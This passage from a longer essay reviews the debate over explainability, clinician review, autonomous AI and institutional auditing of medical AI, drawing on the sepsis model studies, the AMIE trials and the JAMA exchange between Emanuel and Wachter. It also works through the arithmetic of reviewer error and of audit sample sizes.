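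Grote concludes that trial results generalize less well for models than for drugs, and that a model that works at one hospital may fail even at another in the same city. Véliz and colleagues add that a model's results may not hold over time, because many algorithms change as they take in new information, whereas aspirin's mechanism stays the same.

Their most worrying example, though, applies even to an algorithm that never changes. In it, a toxic factory raises the risk of severe cancer in one postal district, and a model correctly learns to treat doubtful scans from that district as serious. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the model still uses the old pattern, so patients have surgery for tumours that would never have threatened their health.

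Ordinary follow-up might not reveal the mistake, because a pathologist who examined the tumour would find cancer and appear to confirm the model's warning. Véliz and colleagues think that only a randomised trial could expose this sort of overtreatment, and that the reliability evidence Durán and Jongsma propose would not reveal it. The thyroid tool could have the same problem, since many of the cancers it finds would be slow-growing.

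Blackman and Veerapen reply that a failure to generalise reflects the quality of the algorithm and its training data, and that openness about development can reveal it. They also note that a model can give a rational-looking explanation and still be wrong, so an explanation would not have reopened the factory question unless someone had thought to ask about postal districts. London never assumed that drug trials transfer perfectly to the clinic, where he says patients often differ from those in trials. These replies show that the instability of models is not in itself a reason to demand explanations. But they also mean that one good trial is weaker evidence for a model than for a drug. Hospitals have to repeat the test when the place, the equipment or the patients change, and somebody has to keep monitoring the model after release.

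### Epic's sepsis model

Many US hospitals run software that scores patients' risk of sepsis from their electronic records, because early treatment saves lives. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. According to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients.

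The first sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, was one of the most widely used sepsis models. By 2021 independent researchers were reporting that it performed poorly. Its AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across several external validations, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so the same product predicted sepsis reasonably well in one setting and no better than chance in another.

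Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. A 2026 validation covering 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, but performance varied widely between institutions. Only a small share of alerts were followed by sepsis, and the number of alerts burdened staff. The study recommends that each hospital test the model locally and find ways to silence unhelpful alerts.

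The first version of the sepsis model failed even though its design was relatively readable. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a penalised regression with fixed coefficients, which is a weighted sum of a patient's features. This is similar to the readable models that Rudin and Caruana recommend, although only people who can see a proprietary model's weights can read it. The second version combines many decision trees, which makes it harder to follow, and is trained on each hospital's own data. It did better, which suggests that fit with the local hospital mattered more than readability, but the comparison is limited because the hospitals differed and the model changed in several ways at once.

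The episode supports London's claim that testing finds faults, but it gives much less support to the idea that medicine can already rely on testing, because the tests came after hospitals had started using the model. Regulation did not guarantee earlier tests for AI devices. Babic and colleagues noted in 2021 that most AI devices cleared by the FDA had gone through a route that requires substantial equivalence to a device already on the market, usually without clinical trials. They want regulators to require well-designed trials for at least some higher-risk devices.

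Trials are slow and expensive, however, and many fail, so Cinà and colleagues warn against starting large numbers of them on tools whose workings are entirely unknown. Developers could first use explanations to discard clinically implausible models, as the pneumonia researchers did. Cinà and colleagues also call the choice between validation and explanation a false one, because every tool needs thorough evaluation whether or not it also needs an explanation. That is correct when two models are equally accurate, but London's argument is about cases where the explainable model is clearly less accurate and someone has to choose between them.

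### What the clinician would still do

Critics of unexplainable AI often object that patients lose their say over treatment or their chance to appeal. Blackman and Veerapen reply that these critics confuse using such an AI with letting it make the decision. If a clinician decides and the AI is only one of the things she considers, the patient can still ask for her reasons and dispute them.

This is a fair answer to arguments about choice and appeal, but it does not help the endocrinologist with the disputed thyroid nodule, who already takes part in the decision and still cannot tell whether she or the tool is right. Blackman and Veerapen compare AI tools to clinical practice guidelines. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone, yet doctors use them every day and depart from them when a patient's circumstances call for it. The endocrinologist could treat the AI's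 output the same way, as one more piece of advice.

The comparison with guidelines is awkward for this side of the debate because London objects to recommendations without evidence. Doctors' acceptance of such recommendations therefore does little to justify them. Doctors can also usually read a guideline panel's reasons and dispute them. The comparison does show that doctors can use advice responsibly without being bound by it.

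Blackman and Veerapen defend the use of opaque AI but reject letting it make decisions alone, on grounds of procedural fairness and European fundamental rights. Their defence therefore depends on clinicians being able to weigh the AI's output sensibly. However, they support their claim that explanations do not enable clinicians to correct AI errors by citing a finding that clinicians "struggle to consistently distinguish between accurate and inaccurate AI predictions". If that holds generally, it also undermines their reliance on clinicians as a safeguard.

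Durán and Jongsma give the clinician a more definite job. They distinguish being justified in believing a result from being justified in acting on it. Suppose a reliable algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Physicians who all want to keep the baby safe could still disagree about treatment. Some would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. More accurate prediction would narrow this disagreement without ending it, because the physicians differ over which risk is worse. Durán and Jongsma want people to make such judgements, with patients where possible, and consider it undesirable for algorithms to replace physicians altogether.

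The division of labour is attractive, but it requires an AI that reports facts and leaves value judgements to people. Véliz and colleagues describe a black box that recommends a course of chemotherapy. The recommendation may already include a judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth, and neither the doctor nor the patient can tell whether it does. Durán and Jongsma themselves suggest that the system offer several suitable treatments, with their risks and side effects. That would help, though the way it ranks them could still hide a preference.

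In their response to reviewers, they add that physicians should be able to judge whether an output is reasonable, understand the input data and its quality, and notice when their own skills are declining. A physician can check the inputs without an explanation of the model, for example by seeing that a scan is blurred. Judging whether the output is reasonable is harder and is limited by the physician's own knowledge of the case.

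Cinà and colleagues fear that clinicians who cannot engage with the reasons for an AI's decisions will become "mere executors" of interventions shown to work. That description would be accurate for some tasks. If an AI screens photographs for one disease and every patient it flags goes to the same specialist, the clinician who approves the referral has few value judgments to make.

London does not call for removing the clinician, but his argument does not require keeping her. He warns against preferring a less accurate decision-maker, whether human or machine, and wants well-designed studies to compare the two on the same task. A hospital could apply the same test to the clinician's review by measuring whether patients do better with it than without it.

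## The view that AI should decide alone where it outperforms clinicians

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 opinion piece in the medical journal JAMA, argues that studies comparing doctors with AI already point towards letting AI work alone in the cognitive parts of medicine. Its lead author, Ezekiel Emanuel, is a bioethicist and former White House health adviser. He wrote it with University of Pennsylvania research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, and Khosla's son Neal, who runs the online primary care company Curai Health.

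Emanuel and his co-authors were answering the common view that AI should assist doctors. Robert Wachter, a physician who has written a book on AI in health care, predicts that doctors aided by AI will provide the highest tier of care, while AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". Emanuel's group expects the opposite, for three reasons.

1. AI already matches or beats licensed physicians at five tasks: getting information from patients, working out the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
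2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly while doctors who rely on it may lose skill.
3. Once AI alone is consistently better than a human alone, a human who corrects it makes the results worse.

*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) forecasts that AI good enough to work alone will probably be ready for "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030. Surgery, childbirth and other physical procedures would stay with people, according to the article, because current robots cannot perform them unaided.

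### AMIE and the simulated clinic

Much of the evidence for the first premise comes from Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a language model trained to interview patients and diagnose them. Tu, Palepu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* that transcripts of real consultations were too noisy and covered too few conditions, so they also trained the model on consultations it simulated. AMIE played the patient, the doctor, a moderator that decided when the conversation was over, and a critic that was given the correct diagnosis and suggested how the doctor could improve. Each round produced 11,686 improved conversations covering 5,230 conditions, which the researchers used to train the next version.

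The final version of *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* compared AMIE with primary care physicians in 159 scenarios. Actors playing patients had two text-chat consultations per scenario, one with AMIE and one with a physician, in random order. Neither the actors nor the specialists who graded the consultations knew which was which. AMIE scored higher than the physicians on 30 of the specialists' 32 measures and 25 of the actors' 26. Medical Economics reports that specialists rated AMIE favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint in 97% of consultations, against 50% for the physicians. AMIE chose appropriate treatment in 90% of cases and the physicians in 37%, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026).

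Tu and colleagues warn that the physicians were not used to consulting by text chat. A newer pilot, *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), suggests that this worsened their performance considerably. It compared AMIE and physicians by text, audio, and video with sound, again with actors. An automated grader scored each consultation against a checklist written for the case.

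| Average score | AMIE | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| History taking, text | 78.3% | 57.5% |
| History taking, audio | 78.3% | 77.5% |
| History taking, video | 81.7% | 72.5% |
| Perception and examination, video | 70.4% | 55.0% |
| Communication and education, video | 90.0% | 72.5% |

When the physicians could speak to patients instead of typing, their history-taking score rose by 20 points and AMIE's lead almost disappeared. The pilot was small, and the uncertainty ranges for history taking by video overlap widely. Even so, the result casts doubt on whether AMIE's large lead in the text study reflects how doctors normally take a history. AMIE's advantage in communication looks more robust, since it held in all three formats.

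Google's researchers have also tested AMIE on harder scenarios. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) compared it with 19 physicians on 105 scenarios, and *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* compared it with 21 physicians on 100 scenarios that each ran over several visits. Actors still played the patients in both studies.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) also tested AMIE with real patients, who chatted with it before seeing a doctor at an urgent care appointment. Doctors who had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary found it helpful in 75% of cases, and in 57% they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. These results are encouraging for using AMIE as an assistant that takes patient histories, but the doctors still made the decisions.

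### Puzzle cases and real patients

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) tested Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator on 56 difficult published cases. The orchestrator had to request information from a "gatekeeper" program, which held the full case and could generate a plausible test result if the original report lacked one. With a budget of $8,000 per case for tests, the orchestrator reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians. It also spent less per case, $2,396 compared with $2,963, according to Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026).

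This is a better test of choosing investigations than a multiple-choice exam. But the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which doctors would normally use for a baffling case. Published puzzle cases also nearly always have something unusual to find, so they cannot show how often the orchestrator would order needless tests for a patient with an ordinary cough. The same applies to another result that Emanuel and his co-authors cite. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while twenty internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302.

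In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024; published in a journal in 2026) tested a reasoning model, a type of language model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. They used both written vignettes and data from a real emergency department. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Narang (2026) that the model's diagnostic performance held up on the real data, so it was not merely a product of artificial test cases. He cautioned that this does not mean using the model would improve patient care, and compared its role to a second set of eyes. Doctors in an emergency department often care less about the exact diagnosis than about whom to treat first, what to do immediately and where to send the patient next.

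A 2023 randomised trial comes closer to measuring a benefit to patients. According to Medical Economics, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, while those whose physicians adjusted it took more than 56 days. The trial is good evidence for one narrow, repetitive task in which the patient's glucose readings soon show whether the dose is right.

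Most of the other studies measure how well someone carries out a step in care. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji points out that hospitals have learned over decades that better scores on such steps do not always produce healthier patients. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an AI support tool improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change how often treatment failed. Clinicians made the decisions in that trial, so it is not direct evidence against AI deciding alone, but it shows why a higher diagnostic score cannot replace a trial that tracks patients' health.

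According to Medical Economics, Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations and that language models can still behave unpredictably when testers try to trip them up. They also acknowledge that in a few recent studies physicians did as well as AI or better, including at diagnosing an intermittent heart rhythm disorder. Emanuel told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that gaps in regulation, liability and payment are holding back tests in real clinics. The cardiologist Eric Topol, whom Southwick also quotes, thinks AI's superiority "remains unproven" without such tests.

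### Whose studies count

The Khoslas would profit if regulators stopped requiring a doctor's involvement, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both OpenAI and his son's company. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, a firm that invests in health care. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies that most opinion pieces in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend, and that he would welcome rebuttals to all of them from people without conflicts of interest.

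The interests are a reason to check which studies the argument leaves out, though they do not show that it is wrong. Emanuel and his co-authors set aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. But as epocrates notes, newer models have also replaced the ones in the studies they rely on.

Proponents of this view can reasonably discount AI's old failures more than its old successes. If an old model beat doctors at a task, its successors probably would too, whereas an old model's defeat is weak evidence about current ones. But this reasoning applies only to flaws that come from outdated technology. A study that forced physicians to type or took away their textbooks would still be flawed with a newer model.

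### When correcting the AI makes things worse

The second and third premises concern what happens as AI improves. Emanuel and his co-authors cite signs that endoscopists lose skill after working with AI. They also cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that when AI outperformed humans, adding a human lowered performance on average. Their other evidence is "algorithm aversion", people's tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About 75% of studies find this aversion, and it is strongest among experts.

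Emanuel tells Southwick that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who overrules it is more likely to introduce an error than to fix one. Such an AI would make 10 mistakes in 10,000 cases. If a doctor corrected 8 of them but also overruled one in every 500 correct decisions, she would add about 20 new mistakes, raising the total from 10 to about 22.

More generally, let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its correct decisions that she wrongly overrides. Her review reduces the number of errors only if

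*c*(1 − *a*) > *wa*, or equivalently *c*/*w* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

If an AI is 99.9% accurate, a reviewer must be at least 999 times as likely to overrule a wrong decision as a right one to avoid lowering its accuracy. The required ratio falls to 9 at 90% accuracy and to 1.5 at 60%, which was o3's score on the complex cases. A reviewer who corrected 30% of o3's errors and wrongly changed 10% of its correct answers would raise its accuracy from 60% to 66%.

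The inequality does not include the doctor's own accuracy. A doctor who is less accurate than the AI overall can still improve its results if she notices the cases it gets wrong, perhaps because she has information it lacks. The third premise is therefore a generalisation from experiments, and it could hold for one task and fail for another. The inequality also weights every error equally, although a reviewer whose changes prevent one death but lead to several unnecessary blood tests may have done well.

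Emanuel and his co-authors compare medicine to chess, but the history of chess partly undermines their third premise. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and no unaided human has beaten an unaided computer since 2005. Yet by their account, AI alone did not surpass the best teams of humans and computers until 2017. If medicine followed the same course, AI could be better than doctors for years before it was better than doctors using AI.

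### Dividing the work instead

Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and Eric Topol make a narrower proposal in a 2025 editorial in the journal Radiology. They would give radiologists and AI separate jobs instead of having both judge the same scan. They argue that radiologists who read scans alongside an AI do not know when to trust it, so they either ignore it or rely on it too much. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes three ways to divide the work.

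- The AI goes first, for example by gathering the relevant history from the patient's record, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- The radiologist goes first and makes the diagnosis, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- The department allocates cases by difficulty, so that AI handles some alone, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest.

Only the last arrangement lets an AI make some decisions without a clinician. For example, the AI might clear normal screening scans by itself and send the abnormal ones to a radiologist.

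Allocation can work even if the AI is worse overall. Take 1,000 scans, of which 700 are easy and 300 hard, and suppose the AI and the radiologist make errors at these invented rates:

| | Errors on easy scans | Errors on hard scans | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reads everything | 7 (1%) | 60 (20%) | 67 |
| Radiologist reads everything | 14 (2%) | 30 (10%) | 44 |
| AI reads easy scans, radiologist reads hard ones | 7 | 30 | 37 |

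Leaving easy scans to the AI and hard ones to radiologists works better than both alternatives, but only if the department can tell which scans are easy. If the AI classifies a scan with a subtle tumour as plainly normal, no radiologist will see that scan. The AI's estimates of its own uncertainty therefore have to be accurate, as well as its diagnoses.

Rajpurkar and Topol say that current evidence supports neither full automation nor the usual practice of having AI and a radiologist read together. They want pilot programmes that measure patients' later outcomes, and perhaps independent bodies to certify AI systems for clinical work. Emanuel and his co-authors treat radiology as an exception. According to epocrates, they think AI and humans work best together there because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists. Both proposals would let AI decide alone only where it has proved better,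 but Rajpurkar and Topol would let that vary from case to case within a department.

### Where there is no specialist

Many places have no doctor to compare the AI with. If a specialist must review every output there, patients get neither the specialist nor the AI. In parts of rural Nigeria without medical experts, health workers have used an app called Ubenwa to detect birth asphyxia, a dangerous lack of oxygen in newborns. In remote parts of India, where few people are trained to find the malaria parasite under a microscope, algorithms are used to screen for the disease. Yet UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI would reserve final decisions on diagnosis and treatment for humans.

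The argument from access does not depend on AI outperforming doctors. Suppose 100 people in a district have a treatable disease, and the only specialist has time to examine a fifth of the population. If she detects 90% of the cases she sees, she will find about 18. An AI that detects only 80% but examines everyone will find 80, more than four times as many.

Letting AI decide alone where there are no specialists is justified only if it is better than the care patients would otherwise get, which is not guaranteed. False alarms are a serious burden when the nearest hospital is a day's journey away, and finding a disease does little good if nobody can treat it. The AI may also be less accurate than expected, because developers often have little data from such places. Local staff may take a long time to discover this without a specialist to confirm diagnoses. The AI should therefore be tested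 in the district where it will be used, and it may be worth sending a sample of cases to a specialist elsewhere. But these problems don't justify requiring review of every case when nobody is available to do it.

The argument supports autonomous AI in a district without specialists, but it does not justify removing specialists from a well-staffed hospital. Some people will see the result as a two-tier system, much like Wachter's "economy class", but it may still be a considerable improvement for patients who would otherwise get no diagnosis.

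### Doctors and doormen

Wachter answered the JAMA article in an essay, "On Straw Men and Doormen". He expects AI to often outperform humans at diagnosis and treatment decisions when it receives well-prepared facts, and he concedes that "we doctors may sometimes get in the way if we try to intervene". But he doubts that AI can get those facts from patients, who often do not know which of their symptoms matter. He cites an Oxford study in which lay people using AI did much worse than AI working from written cases.

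The doorman in the title illustrates a different worry, that doctors may contribute things nobody notices until the doctors are gone. A hotel that replaces its doorman with an automatic door may find out too late that he did more than open the door.

*Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply by Emanuel and Baker-Butler. They object that participants in the Oxford study were passing on somebody else's symptoms, so the "worst headache" of a patient's life could reach the AI as a "bad headache". They think a real patient would have described it properly. This criticism is sensible, but their main counterexample, AMIE, also interviewed people with invented symptoms. Trained actors who have studied a scenario may well describe it more clearly than a frightened patient would.

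Their other counterexample is stronger because it used 461 real visits. An AI from the Cedars-Sinai health system questioned patients by online chat and recommended treatment, and physicians then saw the patients. Reviewers rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77.1% of cases and the physicians' in 67.1%, although the physicians had access to the AI's advice. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* notes that in 111 cases where the two disagreed, at least one recommendation was inadequate or potentially harmful. The physicians made 71 of these recommendations and the AI made 40.

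The study shows that AI can collect useful facts directly from real patients, but the visits were for common acute complaints. The physicians had access to the AI's advice but may not have read it, so their lower score does not prove that they wrongly rejected it. Sensible Medicine endorses the researchers' more modest conclusion that a well-designed tool could help doctors make decisions.

A reader's comment beneath Prasad's post extends Wachter's doubt about facts, arguing that in most studies where AI outperforms clinicians, a human expert has already assembled the case and removed its contradictions. Real records contain old misdiagnoses repeated in later notes, and the commenter describes one record that listed a patient as both pregnant and due for prostate cancer screening. A doctor who adds nothing to a tidy test case might be the only person to notice such an error. Researchers could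 test this by giving the AI the raw record and checking whether it gets both the facts and the diagnosis right.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler respond to the doorman analogy by arguing that keeping an unnecessary doorman does not kill anyone, whereas doctors make the wrong diagnosis in about 12 million cases a year. They compare keeping the doctor in the loop to letting people drive when self-driving cars are safer. Their figures show that diagnosis could be much more accurate, but not whether AI would make fewer errors with the same patients. Emanuel himself told Southwick that this comparison requires better data on doctors' mistakes.

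By September, Wachter agreed with them that AI will eventually be able to turn a messy real case into an accurate summary. The remaining dispute is over how much doctors contribute besides diagnosing and choosing treatment, and whether patients will continue to value that contribution. Prasad suspects that less of this work needs a specialist than doctors think. A patient might prefer AI and home visits from a kind local nurse to traveling to see a distant oncologist.

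The AMA takes a firmer line than Wachter. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that physicians "have to be in the loop", and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an AI to treat them in an emergency department. He also said that carrying out a diagnostic test is not practising medicine. Emanuel and his co-authors could accept that distinction, because they claim only that AI will do certain tasks better. The AMA says in its framework on AI, published the same week as their article, that it does not aim to preserve every task physicians perform today, as Advisory Board's *AI and physicians* (2026) reports. The framework could therefore allow AI to take over some tasks entirely, which conflicts with Whyte's remarks.

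Whyte's question about chest pain concerns what patients want now, which could change if they saw good results. Jolene Ackerson, a former physician assistant who comments on the dispute for Advisory Board, offers a better argument for his position. In intensive care, she more than once felt that something was wrong with a patient whose scans and scores were stable, and acted in time. People remember correct hunches more easily than wrong ones, so such stories cannot show how often intuition helps. But they do describe a clinician with information that was missing from the data, and a comparison that gives the doctor and the AI the same written case cannot measure the value of that information. Like the Khoslas, the AMA has an interest in the answer, because it represents a profession whose income depends on it.

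### What the limits of explanation add

None of the three premises is about explanations. The case for letting an AI decide alone would be just as strong if it could explain its decisions perfectly but doctors still wrongly overruled it too often.

The limits of explanation matter only to the third premise. An obvious way to justify keeping a doctor in the decision is to make her a better reviewer. A good explanation might help her catch more of the AI's errors or reject fewer of its correct decisions. If explanations do neither, defenders of human review lose one of their main ways to improve it.

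Instead of letting the AI decide alone, a hospital could allow a doctor to overrule it only when she has information that it lacked. An endocrinologist could then reject a thyroid tool's flag because the scan belonged to another patient, but not because she read the same image differently. She would need no explanation of the tool's reading, and she would rarely overrule it when it was right.

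## The view that institutions, not individual clinicians, should do the checking

W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, shares Emanuel's doubts about clinicians correcting AI, but he would make others responsible for most of the checking. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2025) describes three levels of checking. Regulators and national laboratories can test a system centrally, a hospital can test it on its own patients, and a clinician can judge whether it is right about an individual patient. Clinicians are currently responsible for much of this work, and Price thinks they are badly placed to do it.

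The case for removing the clinician needs something to replace whatever she did for safety. Checking by institutions is the most developed candidate.

### Ineffective or unavailable

In an interview with Michigan Law, where he teaches, Price says that clinicians are often ineffective as checkers, unavailable, or both. They lack time, they learn to defer to a machine that is usually right, and many trained before anyone taught doctors to look for algorithmic errors. Courses can teach them to look for these errors but can't give them more time. Clinicians are also unavailable in the places where AI could extend care the most, such as districts without specialists.

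Another reason to have institutions do the checking is that even a careful clinician with plenty of time sees too few cases to detect many of an AI's faults. In the earlier example, two thirds of the thyroid tool's flags were false alarms. Suppose the hospital buys a new ultrasound machine and the share rises to three quarters. An endocrinologist who sees 20 flags a month would expect about 13 false alarms before the change and 15 after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 1,000 flags from the whole hospital, the numbers would be about 667 and 750, and chance almost never produces a gap that large.

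Price expects clinicians to stay in the loop for now, and he wants hospitals to say exactly what their role is, because explaining a result kindly to a patient is a different job from checking its accuracy. In the longer term, according to The Regulatory Review, he wants the FDA and bodies such as the Coalition for Health AI to test how systems perform with minimal oversight by clinicians. Experts would then audit random samples of the systems' work. His approach could therefore lead to AI deciding alone in some settings, but only after testing under those conditions.

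### Responsibility without the means

Toro-Tobon and colleagues, whose BMJ article is the source of the disputed nodule, also object that clinician review, an idea borrowed from engineering, unfairly shifts responsibility for an AI's safety from its developers to doctors, who become the final guarantors of systems they did not build. Some medical regulators have accepted this shift. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) quotes a 2024 policy of the US Federation of State Medical Boards that makes the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI". In the same policy, the Federation acknowledges that the physician may be unable to explain how the AI reached its recommendation.

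Developers have a commercial reason to prefer that clinicians do the checking. *Clinician in the AI Loop*, by Hardian Health, a consultancy that advises device makers, says that manufacturers use the clinician to move risk out of their products and to keep a low device classification. A product needs more evidence if clinicians can rely on its output without checking it. If that is right, a clinician's review can make patients less safe even when she does it well, because the developer no longer has to run tests that might have found more errors than she will.

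Abulibdeh and colleagues, whose Lancet viewpoint HIFA summarises, give three reasons why review by a clinician fails. AI can spread existing inequities on a scale no individual doctor could, a single reviewer tends to miss harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, and clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from properly questioning an output. They propose three remedies:

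- clinicians and AI would reason together, with the AI as one voice in the deliberation;
- communities would own part of the governance and could suspend harmful systems;
- liability would move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools.

The second remedy fits the diagnosis best. A doctor who sees one patient at a time cannot notice that a tool refers poor women from one minority less often than everyone else. Noticing this takes people who have figures for each group, and they need the power to act on what they find. Reasoning together is harder to reconcile with the diagnosis, because it requires more time from clinicians who already have too little.

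In the commentary that Duke Health summarises, Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen still see a role for the clinician's judgement. They name four conditions (knowledge, time, authority and the ability to intervene) that an institution has to supply, and they would build these in at every stage, from buying a system to retiring it.

Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026), in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, turn similar conditions into a test applied to one reviewer and one task at a time. A reviewer with a serious shortfall in any one condition fails, and an explanation cannot make up for missing time or authority. Their evidence comes from 64 Reddit threads, so the test is a proposal, but it is easy to apply. The endocrinologist has the authority to reject a flag, but she does not know how often the tool is wrong about nodules that look like cysts,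 and she cannot switch it off if it keeps flagging them. Her hospital could measure that error rate and change who can switch the tool off. An oversight committee can also fail, for instance if it meets twice a year and can only make recommendations.

### How a hospital would check the thyroid tool

The hospital would start by approving one use. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that, before launch, an oversight body decide which patients are eligible, which uses are prohibited, which clinician owns the system and which measures to monitor. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, add a written safety case that ties the AI's authority to evidence from that deployment and lists the remaining risks. They grade each action from A0, where the AI only informs, to A4, where it manages care adaptively. From A3 upwards, the AI can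 act without a person authorising the individual case, so the hospital needs to know which of the tool's actions are graded A3 or higher.

Next, the hospital validates the tool on its own past scans, using nodules whose outcomes pathologists have since established. It then runs the tool silently on new scans as they arrive. Nobody treating the patients sees the output, and staff later compare it with what happened. This exposes faults that tidy historical data can hide, such as a scanner that labels images differently, without putting patients at risk.

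Running an AI silently, with its output hidden from staff, cannot show how they will behave once they see it. According to a study that Price (2026) cites in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, most problem reports about AI devices concerned technical faults, but problems with human use or workflow were four times as likely to harm a patient. *From model failure to system harm* therefore recommends testing how staff respond to incorrect AI advice and estimating the effect on the rest of the hospital. For example, a lower threshold for referral might find more cancers but still make care worse if the extra referrals lengthen the wait for a biopsy.

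If the tool is to clear some nodules alone, it needs escalation rules. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* gives an example from prostate MRI. The system is conservative about ruling out disease and sends uncertain scans to a person. Staff must also hand a case to a radiologist, and record why, if the image is poor or the output does not seem to match the scan. The rule for staff matters because a system can give a wrong result with high confidence.

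Once the tool is in use, the hospital audits a random sample of the decisions that nobody reviewed and breaks the results down by age, sex, ethnicity and type of scanner. It cannot rely on the developer for these figures. Price cites a study of all 903 AI devices the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Fewer than a third reported performance by sex, and fewer than a quarter by age group. Performance also changes over time. Systems that predicted sepsis became much worse in 2020, when the coronavirus pandemic changed who was in hospital.

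Finally, somebody must be able to stop the tool. The hospital decides in advance what will trigger a stop, such as a number of missed cancers or a gap between two groups of patients, so that nobody has to argue about it during an incident. Liu and Liu include a milder response, downgrading the system from acting to advising. They acknowledge that independent evaluators still have to test whether their scheme is feasible and how much work it creates.

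### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose the true rate of serious errors is *p*, and an auditor examines *n* randomly chosen decisions. The chance that none of them contains a serious error is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So if none of the *n* decisions contains a serious error, the auditor can rule out rates above about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, because such rates would produce an error-free sample less than 5% of the time.

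For a hospital that audits 50 decisions a month, the consequences are sobering:

| Clean cases | Rate ruled out | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | above 1 in 100 | 6 months |
| 3,000 | above 1 in 1,000 | 5 years |
| 30,000 | above 1 in 10,000 | 50 years |

If the AI makes 12,000 decisions a year, a sample of 300 cases with no serious errors is still compatible with almost 120 serious errors in that year. Whether this is acceptable depends on how the errors affect patients and how many the clinicians would have made. A sample with one serious error is weaker evidence, because it rules out only error rates above about 1.6%.

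The rule also assumes that the auditor recognises every error she sees. If she recognises only half, 300 clean cases rule out only rates above 2%. An auditor who rereads the scan may miss the same subtle cancer that the tool missed, so it is better to follow patients up to see who develops the disease. That takes time, possibly years for slow-growing thyroid cancers.

Each subgroup needs its own sample. If a tenth of the patients belong to a minority, a random sample of 300 will include about 30 of them. Even if the audit finds no errors in those 30 cases, the error rate in that group could still be nearly 10%. The hospital can sample more of those patients, but this requires more auditing. It also has to start counting again after a major update, because clean results from the old version are weak evidence about the new one.

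Random audits are therefore good at detecting common failures but poor at ruling out rare disasters. A hospital worried about an error that kills one patient in 10,000 also needs other protection, such as a fixed rule that the AI may never change certain drugs.

### Licensing AI as if it were a doctor

In April, four months before their dispute over AI-alone care, Emanuel and Wachter published a proposal in JAMA with Alon Bergman of the University of Pennsylvania on how to license AI that works alone. The article opens by arguing that a shortage of clinicians creates urgent demand for autonomous AI, while existing regulation is badly suited to systems that adapt and can do many different things (reproduced in Hodges, 2026, *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*). Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, had made a similar case, noting that most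 of the 1,000 or more AI tools the FDA had cleared performed narrow, well-defined tasks.

Bergman explained the procedure to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at his university, using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians.

1. The AI takes all three parts of the US medical licensing exam and any relevant specialist exams, and must score at least as well as the median recent human candidate.
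2. It then works in the clinic under supervision, much as a resident does, while clinicians review its cases.
3. If it performs adequately on a set number of patients, it receives a licence for a defined range of work in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps, for example, but not prescribe alone.
4. The licence lasts a year or two, with monitoring throughout, and the AI hands over cases that look serious or fall outside its range.

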